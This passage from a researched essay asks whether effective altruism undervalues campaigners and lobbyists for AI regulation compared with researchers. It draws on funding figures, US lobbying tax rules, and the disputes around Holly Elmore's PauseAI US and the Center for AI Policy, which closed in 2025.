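# Is advocacy for AI regulation undervalued within effective altruism?

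## What effective altruism is, and what its advocates say is wrong

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and direct money and careers to them. Staff of two charities, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, coined the name in 2012 when they founded the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?*. The movement became known for buying bed nets in countries with malaria, where a few thousand dollars can save a child's life. It is also one of the main sources of money and staff for AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing severe harm. Some people in that field who lobby or campaign for AI laws say the movement gives them less respect and less funding than it gives researchers. Others in the movement deny that it respects advocates less, or accept that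 it funds them less and defend the difference.

### How the movement came to fund AI safety

Effective altruists usually choose problems on three criteria: how many lives a problem affects and how badly, how little money it already attracts, and how much good more money could do. Holden Karnofsky thought AI did well on all three. He had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007 and went on to lead Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell's partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) announced that Open Philanthropy would give AI higher priority that year than any other area, though not necessarily more money. His *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), published a few months later, included both AI risk and his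 opinion of the EA community.

The biggest early grant went to academics, when Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. That was most of the roughly $7.5 million it had given to work on AI risk by October 2016, based on figures in the Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

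Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest whose compiler calls many of the numbers best guesses, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million in 2025 and will give perhaps $1 billion in 2026. The next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, directed about $60 million in 2025. So campaigners who say that "EA" does not fund them are largely talking about the judgement of one organisation's grantmakers.

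Respect is spread more widely. 80,000 Hours gives career advice, so it has some influence over which jobs newcomers think are worth having. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it committed its proactive effort to helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. That same month, it separated from the umbrella charity that had housed it. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs conferences and the EA Forum, a website where members post research, ask for money and argue. None of these bodies speaks for the movement.

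### From research to campaigning

Work on AI safety can be ordered by how directly people are trying to get a particular rule adopted. Technical safety research, which tries to make AI systems reliable and keep them under human direction, is the least direct. Russell's centre at Berkeley does this kind of research. AI governance research comes next. It studies which laws, institutions and agreements would make AI safer, without campaigning for them. For example, a lawyer who writes a paper on how liability law should treat AI developers is doing governance research. Liability is one of six subjects that Granted AI, a grants listing site, gives for a recent Coefficient Giving call for proposals.

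Policy work happens in government or close to it, as when a congressional staffer drafts the definitions in an AI bill or an outside expert advises that staffer. Advocacy means trying to get a policy adopted by lobbying, public communication or campaigning. The Center for AI Policy, for example, pressed congressional offices for AI safety legislation. Grassroots campaigning is advocacy by organised members of the public, through protests and calls to legislators. PauseAI US is the usual example.

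The line concerns method and has little to do with how strict a rule someone wants. A governance researcher may privately favour a ban on the largest AI systems while a lobbyist asks only for a reporting requirement. Lobbyists and protesters also differ a good deal, since lobbying is an insider strategy that relies on access to officials, while protest is an outsider strategy that relies on public pressure. People often use the word "policy" for everything between technical research and protest, so someone can sincerely say that effective altruists prize policy while thinking only of staffers and think-tank researchers.

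The movement has no general objection to campaigning. Its own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, presents the Open Wing Alliance as a success. The group used money from EA-inspired donors to campaign for companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and won more than 2,500 commitments. The introduction also praises 1DaySooner, which advocated deliberately infecting volunteers with COVID-19 to test vaccines. Coefficient Giving (2025) likewise takes credit for its early support of the movement to build more housing, and argues that many kinds of advocacy are short of money because their benefits spread too widely for anyone to profit from them. For AI, *Effective altruism in depth* cites a best-selling book, Russell's centre, research agendas, and the alignment teams inside AI companies rather than campaigns. This is weak evidence of a bias, because an introductory page naturally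 favours older and finished successes. Since the movement supports campaigning on other issues, any bias would have to be about campaigning on AI in particular.

### The tax rules

US tax law gives donors a reason to prefer research to lobbying, whatever they think of lobbyists. Donors can deduct gifts to American charities, which are tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, but lobbying may not be a substantial part of a charity's activities, and charities may not take part in election campaigns. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) counts it as lobbying when a charity contacts legislators or their staff about legislation, or urges the public to do so. Pressing a government agency to write a regulation doesn't count, nor does educational work on policy. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a legal guide for Congress, also lists nonpartisan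 research and testimony that a legislature has officially requested as exceptions.

A 501(c)(3) think tank can therefore study AI law all year without using any of its lobbying allowance. The rules are less clear for a protest group. Chung cites a federal case in which appeals to the public on general policy positions counted as lobbying even though they mentioned no specific legislation. Protesters who ask an AI company to stop training a model, and ask nothing of any legislature, would probably not be lobbying under the definition.

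By default, the IRS decides whether a charity's lobbying is "substantial" by weighing all the circumstances, including volunteers' hours, so a cautious board can't be sure how much is allowed. Most charities can instead elect the fixed scale in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*. This lets them spend on lobbying 20 per cent of their first $500,000 of expenditure, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of the rest, up to $1 million in all. A charity that spends $2 million a year may put $250,000 into lobbying, of which, according to Chung, only $62,500 may go on urging the public to contact legislators. The limit reaches $1 million at a budget of $17 million, so a charity that spends $50 million a year can use only 2 per cent of it for lobbying. A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25 per cent tax on the excess, and it loses its tax exemption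 if it normally spends more than one and a half times the limit. Chung quotes a 2012 estimate that under 2 per cent of eligible charities had elected the scale.

Groups that want to lobby without limit can organise under section 501(c)(4), the category for "social welfare" organisations. The IRS lets them make lobbying their sole or primary activity, but donors generally cannot deduct their gifts as charitable contributions, according to the IRS's *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations*. The same gift therefore costs an American taxpayer more when it goes to a lobbying group than when it goes to a university. Private foundations also face stricter limits on political activity than public charities do. These rules might explain some of any funding gap, but not all of it, since a 501(c)(3) group can still do a great deal of public communication about AI, petition agencies and lobby within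 its allowance.

### The older complaint about systemic change

From about 2015, critics made a broader version of the campaigners' complaint, saying that effective altruists bought bed nets but neglected the politics that kept people poor. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan reviewed William MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (London Review of Books, 2015) and traced the neglect partly to the movement's method. She wrote that it is hard enough to quantify the value of a charity's programme, and that nobody knows how to quantify the consequences of reorganising a society. The movement, she wrote, "doesn't try to understand how power works, except to better align itself with it." Some effective altruists welcomed the review, including the member who opened the EA Forum's *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better* and ranked it among the most thoughtful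 outside criticism in some time.

80,000 Hours had already replied to this kind of criticism that July, and the EA Forum's *Systemic change* page still lists the reply. 80,000 Hours argued that nothing in the movement's principles rules out legal or political change, and that effective altruists should work for a reform if it would do the most good. It said some already were, through grants for criminal justice and immigration reform and lobbying for farm animals, and that the movement had started with bed nets because the evidence there was strongest.

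That seems correct as a statement of principle, but less convincing as a description of habit. Giving What We Can's *Go big or go home* concedes that systemic change is less prominent in the movement's discussions, and often only implicit when it does come up. *Summary of my academic paper "Effective Altruism and Systemic Change"* offers a reason. Effective altruists look for neglected problems because they tend to assume diminishing returns, where each extra dollar does a little less good than the one before. Political change can instead have increasing returns. A campaign that wins 49 of the 51 votes it needs has changed no law, so the final effort produces the whole result, even though it looks like adding to a crowded cause. A method designed for bed nets would tend to undervalue that final effort. On the other side, 80,000 Hours' *Systemic change becomes non-systemic change and vice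 versa*, whose author leans towards systemic change, quotes a friend's suspicion that most people are biased against the non-systemic kind, and would vote to treat the causes of poverty over its symptoms whatever the evidence showed.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who is not part of the organised movement, defended this wariness of politics in Slate Star Codex's *Beware Systemic Change* (2015). He distinguished problems that persist because nobody has paid to solve them, such as curable disease, from problems that persist because people disagree, as they do about raising the minimum wage. He argued that if effective altruists raise $10 million for each party in an election, they cancel each other out and waste $20 million. If they all back one side, they may all be wrong, as many educated people were about the Soviet Union in the 1920s. He also argued that politics would drive away recruits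 who disagree. After reading the comments, Alexander added a note that he was no longer sure of the first half of his argument, though he still thought losing recruits was a real cost.

Alexander counted AI risk among the uncontested causes because people who thought it silly were happy to let others work on it. That was a fair description of research in 2015, but it does not fit a bill that AI companies lobby against. His argument about waste also depends on both sides keeping a truce, and the companies have not agreed to one. Alexander also wrote that even supporters of AI risk charities agreed that they should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces", for fear of seeming weird. If that view was common, the movement's early AI work developed among people who saw public campaigning as a risk, but one blogger's impression cannot establish how common it was.

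### Three claims, and what would test them

"Undervalued" can mean that advocates get less respect, that they get fewer resources, or that the movement is making a mistake in how it treats them. People who make this complaint often don't distinguish between these claims, but any one can be true while the other two are false.

Advocacy can get less respect or less money than research without being undervalued, and it can be undervalued even when it gets as much of both. Suppose a donor decides that lobbying is the most effective use of money in AI safety and pays a Washington firm as much as any research institute gets, but people at conferences still admire the researchers and treat the lobbyists as hired help. If the lobbyists do the job just as well with less respect, there may be no mistake. Now suppose everyone admires a volunteer protest group that needs $200,000 for travel and placards,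 while a laboratory needs $20 million for computers. The group gets far less money, but that may be the right amount. Finally, suppose advocates and researchers have equal respect and equal budgets, and a major AI bill faces a close vote next month. Another million dollars might well do more in lobbying than in research, in which case equal treatment would undervalue advocacy. Equal treatment could also overvalue advocacy, if the campaigners were alienating the legislators whose votes they wanted.

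The three probably reinforce one another, because low standing can discourage applicants, and a shortage of applicants looks to a funder like a shortage of good projects. But low funding has other possible causes. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, argues that most of the money donors want to spend is held up because too few people can vet proposals. The post is meant to recruit such people, so its diagnosis is not disinterested. If it is right, new advocacy groups might be waiting for money simply because nobody has had time to evaluate them.

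Surveys could test the claim about respect by asking the same effective altruists to rate technical researchers, governance researchers, government staffers and campaigners separately. A high score for "policy" as a whole would be little evidence of respect for campaigners. It would also help to look at whom organisers invite to speak and which careers advisers recommend. Campaigners' own accounts can show that slights happen and what form they take, but they are not a reliable guide to how often, since people whom the movement treated well have less reason to write about it.

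Claims about resources can be checked partly against grant databases and tax filings, but someone has to sort the grants by kind of work, and many groups both publish research and lobby. Some grants are also not public, and *AI safety funder bulletin* could not find the total of Coefficient Giving's non-public AI grants. Totals also need to be compared with what advocates asked for, because a small sum can mean that funders turned down many proposals or that they received few.

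The claim that the movement has made a mistake is the hardest to test, because it depends on what the next dollar or recruit would achieve in each kind of work, and nobody observes that directly. The available evidence is indirect, such as whether past campaigns changed laws, whether protest helped or hurt the moderates in other movements, and whether AI bills failed for lack of lobbying or for some other reason. The answer also depends on views about AI. Someone who expects dangerous systems within five years and trusts legislators to write decent rules will value advocacy much more than someone who expects them in thirty years or thinks early regulation would do harm. Those two people could disagree about whether the movement has made a mistake even if they agreed on every survey result and grant total.

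## The case that campaigners are looked down on

Much of the complaint about respect comes from Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US. She has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard, where she organised effective altruists. She spent about a decade in the movement before leaving a research job at the think tank Rethink Priorities to campaign. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an interview from around the start of 2024, she said the turning point came in spring 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, had published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, and polls showed that most Americans liked the idea. People in AI safety had long said they avoided public campaigning because voters could not grasp the problem and politicians would think them crazy. Elmore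 thought the polls had removed this reason and expected others to start campaigning, but they were less interested than she had hoped, so she did it herself.

Elmore's first protest, outside Meta's building in San Francisco, drew 25 people who objected to the company releasing its language models for anyone to use and modify. She set up PauseAI US to continue this work, and it wants a worldwide pause on building more powerful AI until it is safe to resume. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, a 2024 appeal to Forum members, Elmore recalled that she could quit her job because of a grant from a programme called Lightspeed and donations from individuals of between about $400 and $10,000 each. Manifund, a charity, then let her raise money under its 501(c)(3) status while she set up her own charity and 501(c)(4) arm.

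Elmore wrote in that appeal that she had no big funders. By about the end of 2025 she had several, including the Future of Life Institute, she told a reader of her newsletter. She was then projecting a yearly budget of $440,000 and trying to raise $1 million for 2026 so that she could hire beyond a staff of three. When a Forum member mentioned the group's trouble raising money, she objected that it was doing well for its age. Her complaint is therefore mostly about respect and one funder in particular.

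### How Elmore explains it

Elmore's explanation begins with the years when politicians would not listen, and people worried about AI could only try to solve the technical problem themselves or influence the companies building the systems. She says members trained for technical work, which as a result has the highest status among them. In *You can just leave EA*, she adds that around 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism refocused its recruitment on producing "core" members, who would go into a handful of careers. People who took part in other ways, even by giving money, no longer counted as real insiders.

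Technical careers then made access to AI companies valuable. Elmore says most objections to a pause come down to worry about losing a good reputation with the industry. In June 2025 she wrote in her EA Forum thread, *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, that the movement had a "serious courage problem". She described a fear of opposing the companies and squeamishness about explaining the danger in words that ordinary people understand.

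Protest is looked down on even more, because it is so public. Elmore told The Inside View that many people in technology see protesting as something the political left does, and think a clever person would make enough money or do a deal in private and never need to protest. She said they also think a small crowd looks weak, so they would never start with one. She complains that effective altruists stayed away from her protests and then cited the small turnout as a reason to dismiss the whole strategy.

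Elmore has a point, because a small crowd is poor evidence against protest when the people citing it didn't attend. But their absence can't be the main reason the crowds were small. She says 70 to 80 per cent of the public like the idea of a pause once someone explains it to them, and a group with that much support shouldn't need effective altruists to draw a large crowd. She would presumably answer that organising takes time, since she says everything she has organised started small and grew.

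### Who else describes the same thing

The rest of her explanation concerns other people's motives, which are hard to check. Someone who avoids a protest for fear of losing a job offer behaves like someone who avoids it because they expect it to fail. People's accounts of their own motives are better evidence, and at least one supports her. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, replied to Elmore's June 2025 post that he had struggled with courage himself, especially while he was there. He said the companies had made it cool to race ahead and uncool to say that doing so might well kill everyone, and that money, status and peer pressure affect even people who think themselves immune. His reply received 42 karma (the Forum's vote score), and the post itself received 39.

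Esben Kran, a technical researcher who works with AI companies when it improves safety, wrote in the same thread that the policy professionals they had met were "infinitely scared" to mention extinction or a pause, and invited insiders to correct this impression. Chris Leong agreed that many people in AI governance lack courage, but doubted that scolding them would help unless someone also set out a realistic alternative.

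These replies are good evidence that people hold back from speaking plainly about AI, but much weaker evidence that they look down on those who do speak. Someone who is afraid to say "extinction" in a meeting may admire a protester who writes it on a placard, or may find the protester embarrassing. Kokotajlo's account is consistent with either reaction. Elmore treats fear and contempt as one attitude, but her critics could accept that people are afraid to speak while denying that they feel contempt for those who do.

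Leong had ended by wishing that someone would write "The case for being bold". A week later Nate Soares published something close to it, MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned for many years that advanced AI could kill everyone. He urged people to say what they believe about the danger loudly and often, "even (and perhaps especially)" if they work in AI policy. He argued that listeners are good at reading social cues, so a speaker who seems ashamed of a belief leads them to treat it as shameful, while one who presents the danger as obvious and serious is more likely to get a serious hearing. According to one reader's summary, Soares also suspects that people mistake their own discomfort at saying something unusual for evidence that others would react badly to it.

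Soares is asking insiders to speak as openly as campaigners do, and he doesn't say that anyone disrespects campaigners. Readers disagreed about how common the problem is. One doubted that the effect was big and could think of nobody who lacked conviction before elected officials for the reason under discussion. Another answered that people rarely speak with full conviction when the stakes feel high, and that anyone who sees it everywhere may have set too low a standard. Another reader admitted having been more cautious than they now wished, partly because of the prevailing advice to be careful. Kokotajlo's evidence is of the same kind, and there is not much of it.

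### The argument from closeness to AI companies

Elmore puts most of the blame on AI companies, above all Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In her comments on the Forum, she calls the movement's AI safety work "a talent program for Anthropic". She argues that plenty of useful technical work could in theory happen elsewhere, but that people who train for work tied to the most advanced systems tend to end up at the companies that build them. Once the most talented members want jobs at these companies, criticising the companies becomes awkward within the movement, and campaigning against them even more so.

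Elmore also thinks that the companies changed what counts as safety research. She told The Inside View that people now consider it cutting-edge to build a more capable system and then test it, which treats further development as part of the safety work. Social ties in the San Francisco Bay Area strengthen the effect, because activists and company staff go to the same parties and date one another. Elmore compared this to climate campaigners and oil executives doing the same. She thinks outsiders find it baffling, and reasonably doubt that a technology can be so dangerous if the people warning about it are helping to build it.

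Other members have made similar arguments. One Forum commenter wrote that a person hoping for a salary of several hundred thousand dollars at Anthropic has good reason to avoid a fuss and keep away from PauseAI. Another, replying to Elmore's farewell post, *"Influence from within" on AI doesn't work, so bye bye*, thought fear of social risk was the main reason so few people openly oppose working at these companies. The same commenter added that most members can't judge whether people can improve a company from the inside, so they defer to those who favour trying.

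Joe Carlsmith's move from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, which he announced in November 2025, is the sort of case Elmore has in mind. In a long explanation of his decision, he wrote that technology like Anthropic's had a significant probability of destroying humanity's future. Elmore responded on Twitter with "Sellout". The move shows that people do go from the movement's main funder to an AI company, but not that the prospect of a job shaped Carlsmith's earlier views on campaigning. It is also not obvious that he was afraid to speak, since he published that warning about his next employer.

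If closeness to the companies had shaped members' opinions, those opinions would probably be friendlier to the companies than they are. A commenter on Elmore's farewell post quoted a survey of Forum users in which 13 per cent wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 26 per cent wanted some form of pause now, and 21 per cent wanted one if a particular event or threshold occurred. Only 5 per cent wanted to accelerate AI in a safe American laboratory. Respondents to Forum surveys are not a random sample of the movement, and they may include few of the people Elmore has in mind. Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with her remark in the post that effective altruism had become "a facet of the enemy".

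Another reader replied that the post was aimed at people who think AI companies have a double-digit chance of killing everyone, yet stay friendly with the companies' employees or take a salary from the companies. The survey does not count those people. On this reading, the survey even supports Elmore, because if 39 per cent of respondents wanted a pause now or no AGI at all, it is strange that so few campaign for either.

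Some of them may think that campaigning for a pause now is a bad use of effort. David Denkenberger put this view to Elmore by quoting the researcher Carl Shulman, who had said that an early pause would be far down his list of requests to policymakers because it would use a lot of political capital relative to its benefit. Shulman preferred to give governments the power to supervise AI companies. Elmore replied that Shulman had since told her he was objecting to unilateral pauses. Denkenberger answered that Shulman would still apparently rather have a general pause later than now. Elsewhere Elmore has called it "asinine" to think that society gets only one chance to pause, because she thinks support would grow as the idea became familiar. This is a disagreement about strategy, and Shulman's position doesn't depend on thinking less of protesters.

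Elmore's most serious accusation is against Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. In 2024 she wrote that it would not fund her "for political reasons". About a year later she said that in 2023 its staff had lied to her and given her nonsensical reasons for not exploring a pause, because they served Anthropic's interests. She offers no evidence of that motive beyond her own reading of what they told her. A Forum member pointed out that a refusal could mean anything from strong opposition to a proposal that fell just short. In a separate discussion about why the funder did not back several advocacy groups, an Open Philanthropy employee, speaking personally, conceded that it had published less of its thinking on the subject than would be ideal, which makes her suspicion easier to understand but doesn't confirm it.

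### Forum votes and the donation election

Elmore says that everything she has written since she began working on an AI pause has met with "snobby discouragement", with the general message that advocacy isn't clever enough for effective altruists. She has 7,752 karma on the Forum from 52 posts and several hundred comments, which makes her one of its most successful writers. But that total is weak evidence against her claim, because it includes karma from popular work on other subjects, such as a series on rodent poison.

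Her posts about AI are a better test, and they have mostly done well too. One member found that on average they had gained significant karma over about two years, and that two comments accusing effective altruism of being too cosy with AI companies had scored 51 and 39. The most hostile posts did worse. One that told readers they were deluded and should wake up finished on 3 points after 60 votes, so many of those votes must have been upvotes. Elmore also listed two follow-ups to her farewell post as "downvoted to hell". She has noticed that new posts often attract disagreement at first and recover only after many people have seen them. This could be because the site's most frequent readers like her less than occasional readers do, or because people who dislike a title vote faster.

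Votes measure what readers think of a piece of writing, and effective altruists often reward criticism of themselves. A member might well upvote a post accusing the movement of cowardice and still advise a student against a career in protest. The moderators seem to have had similarly mixed attitudes. Elmore says they reprimanded her for how she expressed her anger in the same week that they featured one of her posts.

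The Forum's annual donation election comes closer to measuring support for the group itself. Members rank charities, and the top three share a pot of money. In 2024, 485 people voted. *2024 Donation Election Results* (Tremlett, 2024) reports that PauseAI US finished among the top three runners-up, with 43 first-choice votes, more than two of the three winners received. It won no money because the count eliminates the charities with the fewest first-choice votes one by one and passes their votes to the voters' next choices, and the winners were on more ballots. Each winner appeared on about 250, compared with 166 for PauseAI US.

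| Charity | Ballots ranking it | First places | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrimp Welfare Project | 260 | 36 | Winner |
| EA Animal Welfare Fund | 251 | 60 | Winner |
| Rethink Priorities | 249 | 32 | Winner |
| Wild Animal Initiative | 192 | 24 | Runner-up |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 187 | 44 | Runner-up |
| PauseAI US | 166 | 43 | Runner-up |

None of the other five works mainly on AI, so no specialist AI research group did better than the protesters. This is some evidence against the claim that members in general rank campaigners below researchers, but voters were dividing someone else's money and may have assumed that research groups had richer backers.

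The group also had determined opponents. Of the 44 people who ranked every charity, 10 put PauseAI US last, twice as many as for any other candidate. A commenter who calculated this thought the pattern was mostly noise, but also some evidence that the group is unusually divisive. Others have said that it does harm. In the discussion of *Where I am donating in 2024*, a commenter planning to raise funds for another organisation judged PauseAI "likely to be net-negative, especially PauseAI US". Elmore didn't enter the next election because her father was dying and she had no time, but she also said that she had spent many hours answering demanding questions in the previous one. Some donors had given separately after reading her answers.

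### Objections to her tone

Several of Elmore's critics share her aims. A man who had given PauseAI $30,000, partly because of her earlier posts, replied to her farewell that writing off people like him was a bad idea. A newsletter reader who still considered himself an effective altruist told her that much of what she said about him seemed "very off base". Around the end of 2025, she accused another critic of threatening to stop caring about AI risk because she had made him uncomfortable. Someone else replied that this critic had worked with a member of her team on a project supporting grassroots pressure on Congress, and was the kind of person she should consider hiring.

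The order of events counts against the view that members respect campaigners and merely dislike being insulted. In December 2022, after fraud brought down the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, Elmore asked members not to tear down one another's organisations. Her main case for public advocacy, written in 2023, answered objections one by one and invited more. By her account, Open Philanthropy turned her away that same year, so the anger of 2025 can't explain the first refusals, though it may explain some later ones. She now sees little reason to be polite. She says anyone who cares about the world should want to know whether grassroots campaigning works, however much she annoys them. At least one commenter thought her bluntness attracts people who have grown tired of the movement's manners.

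Elmore's list of targets has also grown. In a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she accused MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Shapira himself of selling out. Shapira sympathises with her but objected to her psychoanalysing people. In a later interview, *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, she argued that Yudkowsky's public behaviour alienates the people PauseAI US needs to reach. Insiders have much the same worry about protesters, so she evidently doesn't think it is always a cover for snobbery.

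A dispute in February 2024 shows how hard it can be to tell disrespect from ordinary criticism. Elmore's press release for a protest she led at OpenAI wrongly said that the company had changed its charter, when it had changed its usage policy. She corrected the mistake and told the protesters. Mikhail Samin, who attended, accepted that the error was honest but argued that the final message still misled people, because OpenAI's work with the Pentagon concerned cybersecurity and preventing suicide among veterans. He wanted the community to find ways to stop individuals from making such decisions. Elmore answered that PauseAI US was not an effective altruist organisation and did not need the movement's approval. By her account, Samin's draft justified the demand by calling her "a high status EA". If so, he was holding her to a stricter standard because he thought she had more standing than most.

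Some hostility may come from people confusing PauseAI with Stop AI, a separate group. One Forum commenter blamed PauseAI for protesters who had interrupted a talk with the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, then withdrew the accusation after learning that they came from Stop AI. Elmore says she had expelled Stop AI's founders from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law and stage disruptive stunts.

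### Newer members and the core

Elmore's answer to the votes and the election is that younger and less involved members like the idea of a pause, much as the public does, and that the opposition comes from a core community in the Bay Area and Washington. In *You can just leave EA*, she argues that this core decides what the movement counts as effective, because it provides the teaching materials, controls the money and sets the trends. She says that at Rethink Priorities the wish to please Open Philanthropy affected how clearly she could think. A member who works on global development replied that he hardly recognised this picture, but acknowledged that he was much less involved than she had been.

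This is plausible for funding, since one organisation supplies most of it. It fits the Forum votes less well, because the site gives more weight to the votes of members with a lot of karma, who are rarely newcomers. It also narrows the complaint that effective altruists look down on campaigners to one about perhaps a few hundred influential people, whose opinions would barely show up in a Forum poll. Elmore doesn't always keep to the narrower version, and has also written that "the average EA actually is complicit" in making OpenAI and Anthropic look safer than they are. The two versions would need different evidence, and the votes weaken only the broad one.

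Elmore thinks Forum members whom argument has not persuaded will change their minds when a pause becomes more popular, and she told them so around the end of 2025. Politicians have since begun to support one, including Abdul El-Sayed, a candidate for the US Senate, according to Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026). If members warm to campaigners as such endorsements accumulate, Elmore could fairly say she predicted it. That would not prove members had been following fashion, because a member who thought a pause had no chance of becoming law would have good reason to reconsider once Senate candidates were asking for one.

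## The case that AI governance has too many researchers and too few advocates

Elmore complains mostly about respect, while Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer who ran the Center for AI Policy until it closed in 2025, complains about staff and money. He thinks AI governance employs far too many people to study policy and far too few to persuade anyone to adopt it, and he blames the small group of organisations that pay for both. He had a stake in the question, because most of those organisations had just declined to keep his group open.

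### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy started with money from private donors and from Lightspeed, the programme that also helped Elmore quit her job. Green-Lowe says the Center launched in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had political experience. Much of that team left soon after the Center made its first professional hires. Green-Lowe had joined to draft legislation but ended up also running the organisation and raising its money. The Center did not reach its full staff of ten until January 2025, and he estimates that it averaged about six over its life.

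The Center for AI Policy wanted a federal law that would bind every American developer of the most advanced AI systems. Green-Lowe chose Congress because a president can cancel a predecessor's orders and the federal government can override the states, whereas Congress rarely repeals its own laws. The Center was a 501(c)(4) group, according to its *2024 Democratic National Convention* page, so it could lobby for such a law without limit.

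The lobbying consisted mainly of half-hour meetings with congressional staff. Two lobbyists covered 535 members and about 250 committees and subcommittees, and the Center met with most of the people responsible for AI policy about once a quarter. By May 2025 it had held 406 meetings. It also ran briefings and happy hours for staffers, and in February 2025 it brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate how AI could be misused. Green-Lowe was shocked by how little some offices knew. In December 2024 he met with at least five that had assumed whistleblower laws already covered AI developers, and in April 2025 a district office director asked him for something explaining what a data centre is.

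The Center's main product was a model bill, the Responsible AI Act, released in April 2024. Green-Lowe revised it in April 2025 to appeal to Republicans, giving more work to private auditors and less to a new bureaucracy. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to undergo outside audits. A small federal office would check the audits and could block a system's release if it found one unsatisfactory. If several firms together caused a catastrophe, a victim could recover the full damages from any of them, so a developer could not avoid paying because its business partner had no money. Private groups could sue only if they had suffered at least $1 billion in damage. The largest data centres would have to know who their customers were, and wholesalers would have to report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter. The government could act immediately against a system that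 was escaping human control. Green-Lowe estimated that the regime would cost about $60 million a year for the government and $1 billion for the industry.

This is much less than PauseAI US wants. Green-Lowe thought a worldwide moratorium would probably protect people better if anyone could enact and enforce one. But when he raised the idea with staffers, he got "blank stares" and the meeting soon ended, while proposing mandatory audits got him invited back. He also hoped the bill would give the government the records and technical staff it would need if it ever decided to impose a pause.

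It is hard to judge how much the Center achieved. Green-Lowe says three congressional offices accepted its changes to their bills, for example to give a safety office more power, but none of the bills passed. He will not name the offices because that would break Washington etiquette, so outsiders cannot check his best evidence. The Center's public endorsements are easier to verify. It backed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It was the only organisation listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on ways for companies that sell synthetic DNA to check who is buying it. Green-Lowe finds it "pretty insane" that nobody else endorsed such an uncontroversial bill. He has a point, but an endorsement takes very little staff time, so the episode may be evidence of reluctance to lobby more than of a shortage of lobbyists.

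### How the money ran out

The Center raised money easily in 2024. Several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a single half-hour call, and Green-Lowe estimated that finding a new employee took him 80 hours, while raising a year's pay for that person took about one hour. In 2025 the Center's funding fell by more than half. In May it had about $150,000 left and was spending $133,000 a month, and he appealed to Forum members to save it.

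He listed eight funders he approached without success: Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, MIRI, and two individuals, Scott Alexander and JueYan Zhang. None would give him a specific criticism of the Center's work. He heard that other groups looked more promising, that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer, or that third parties had advised against the Center.

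Timidity is not a good explanation for all of these refusals. MIRI was about to publish Soares's essay urging people to speak boldly about extinction, so it can hardly have turned the Center down for being too frank. Not everyone on the list clearly refused, either. Someone from Manifund replied that it had not spoken with the Center before, and offered at least $50,000 from its limited budget for 501(c)(4) groups if the Center could raise that much through Manifund's site.

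Readers of the appeal disagreed about how to interpret the refusals. One thought the Center was probably the best available use of extra money and gave $10,000. Another warned of adverse selection, arguing that when every large funder has passed on a well-known group, an ordinary donor who steps in is probably missing something, because funders often have private information and little reason to publish criticism. This is sensible advice for a donor but weaker evidence that the funders were right. Some of them relied on what third parties had told them, so the eight refusals rested partly on the same rumours and were not independent judgements. A third reader suspected, but was not confident, that funders with investments in AI companies, or with friends who had them, preferred groups that would not slow the companies down. The same reader pointed out that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor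 in Anthropic, had funded the Center.

The appeal failed and the Center closed. A former staff member later wrote an account of why. The writer had first assumed that funders broadly opposed advocacy, but people who knew the funders said the Center's own mistakes mattered more. It had lacked technical expertise, hired too quickly and put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and two founding members had left early because of arguments about direction. The writer came to accept much of this but still thought funders set too high a standard for advocacy groups, partly because they feared a clumsy campaign would backfire. Nobody the writer consulted thought the Center had done more harm than good.

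That account deserves more weight than the appeal, because its writer was conceding points against their own side. But it does not refute Green-Lowe's wider argument, since funders could have been right to give up on the Center and still be funding too little advocacy overall.

### Counting researchers and advocates

Green-Lowe set out the wider argument in a series of seven posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, which opens with the appeal for money. He argues that good policy ideas do not spread by themselves. He estimates that the average congressional staffer has 20 or 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so somebody has to turn a paper into a proposal, bring it to the office and come back when the staff forget. He then tried to find out how many people in the United States do this for a living.

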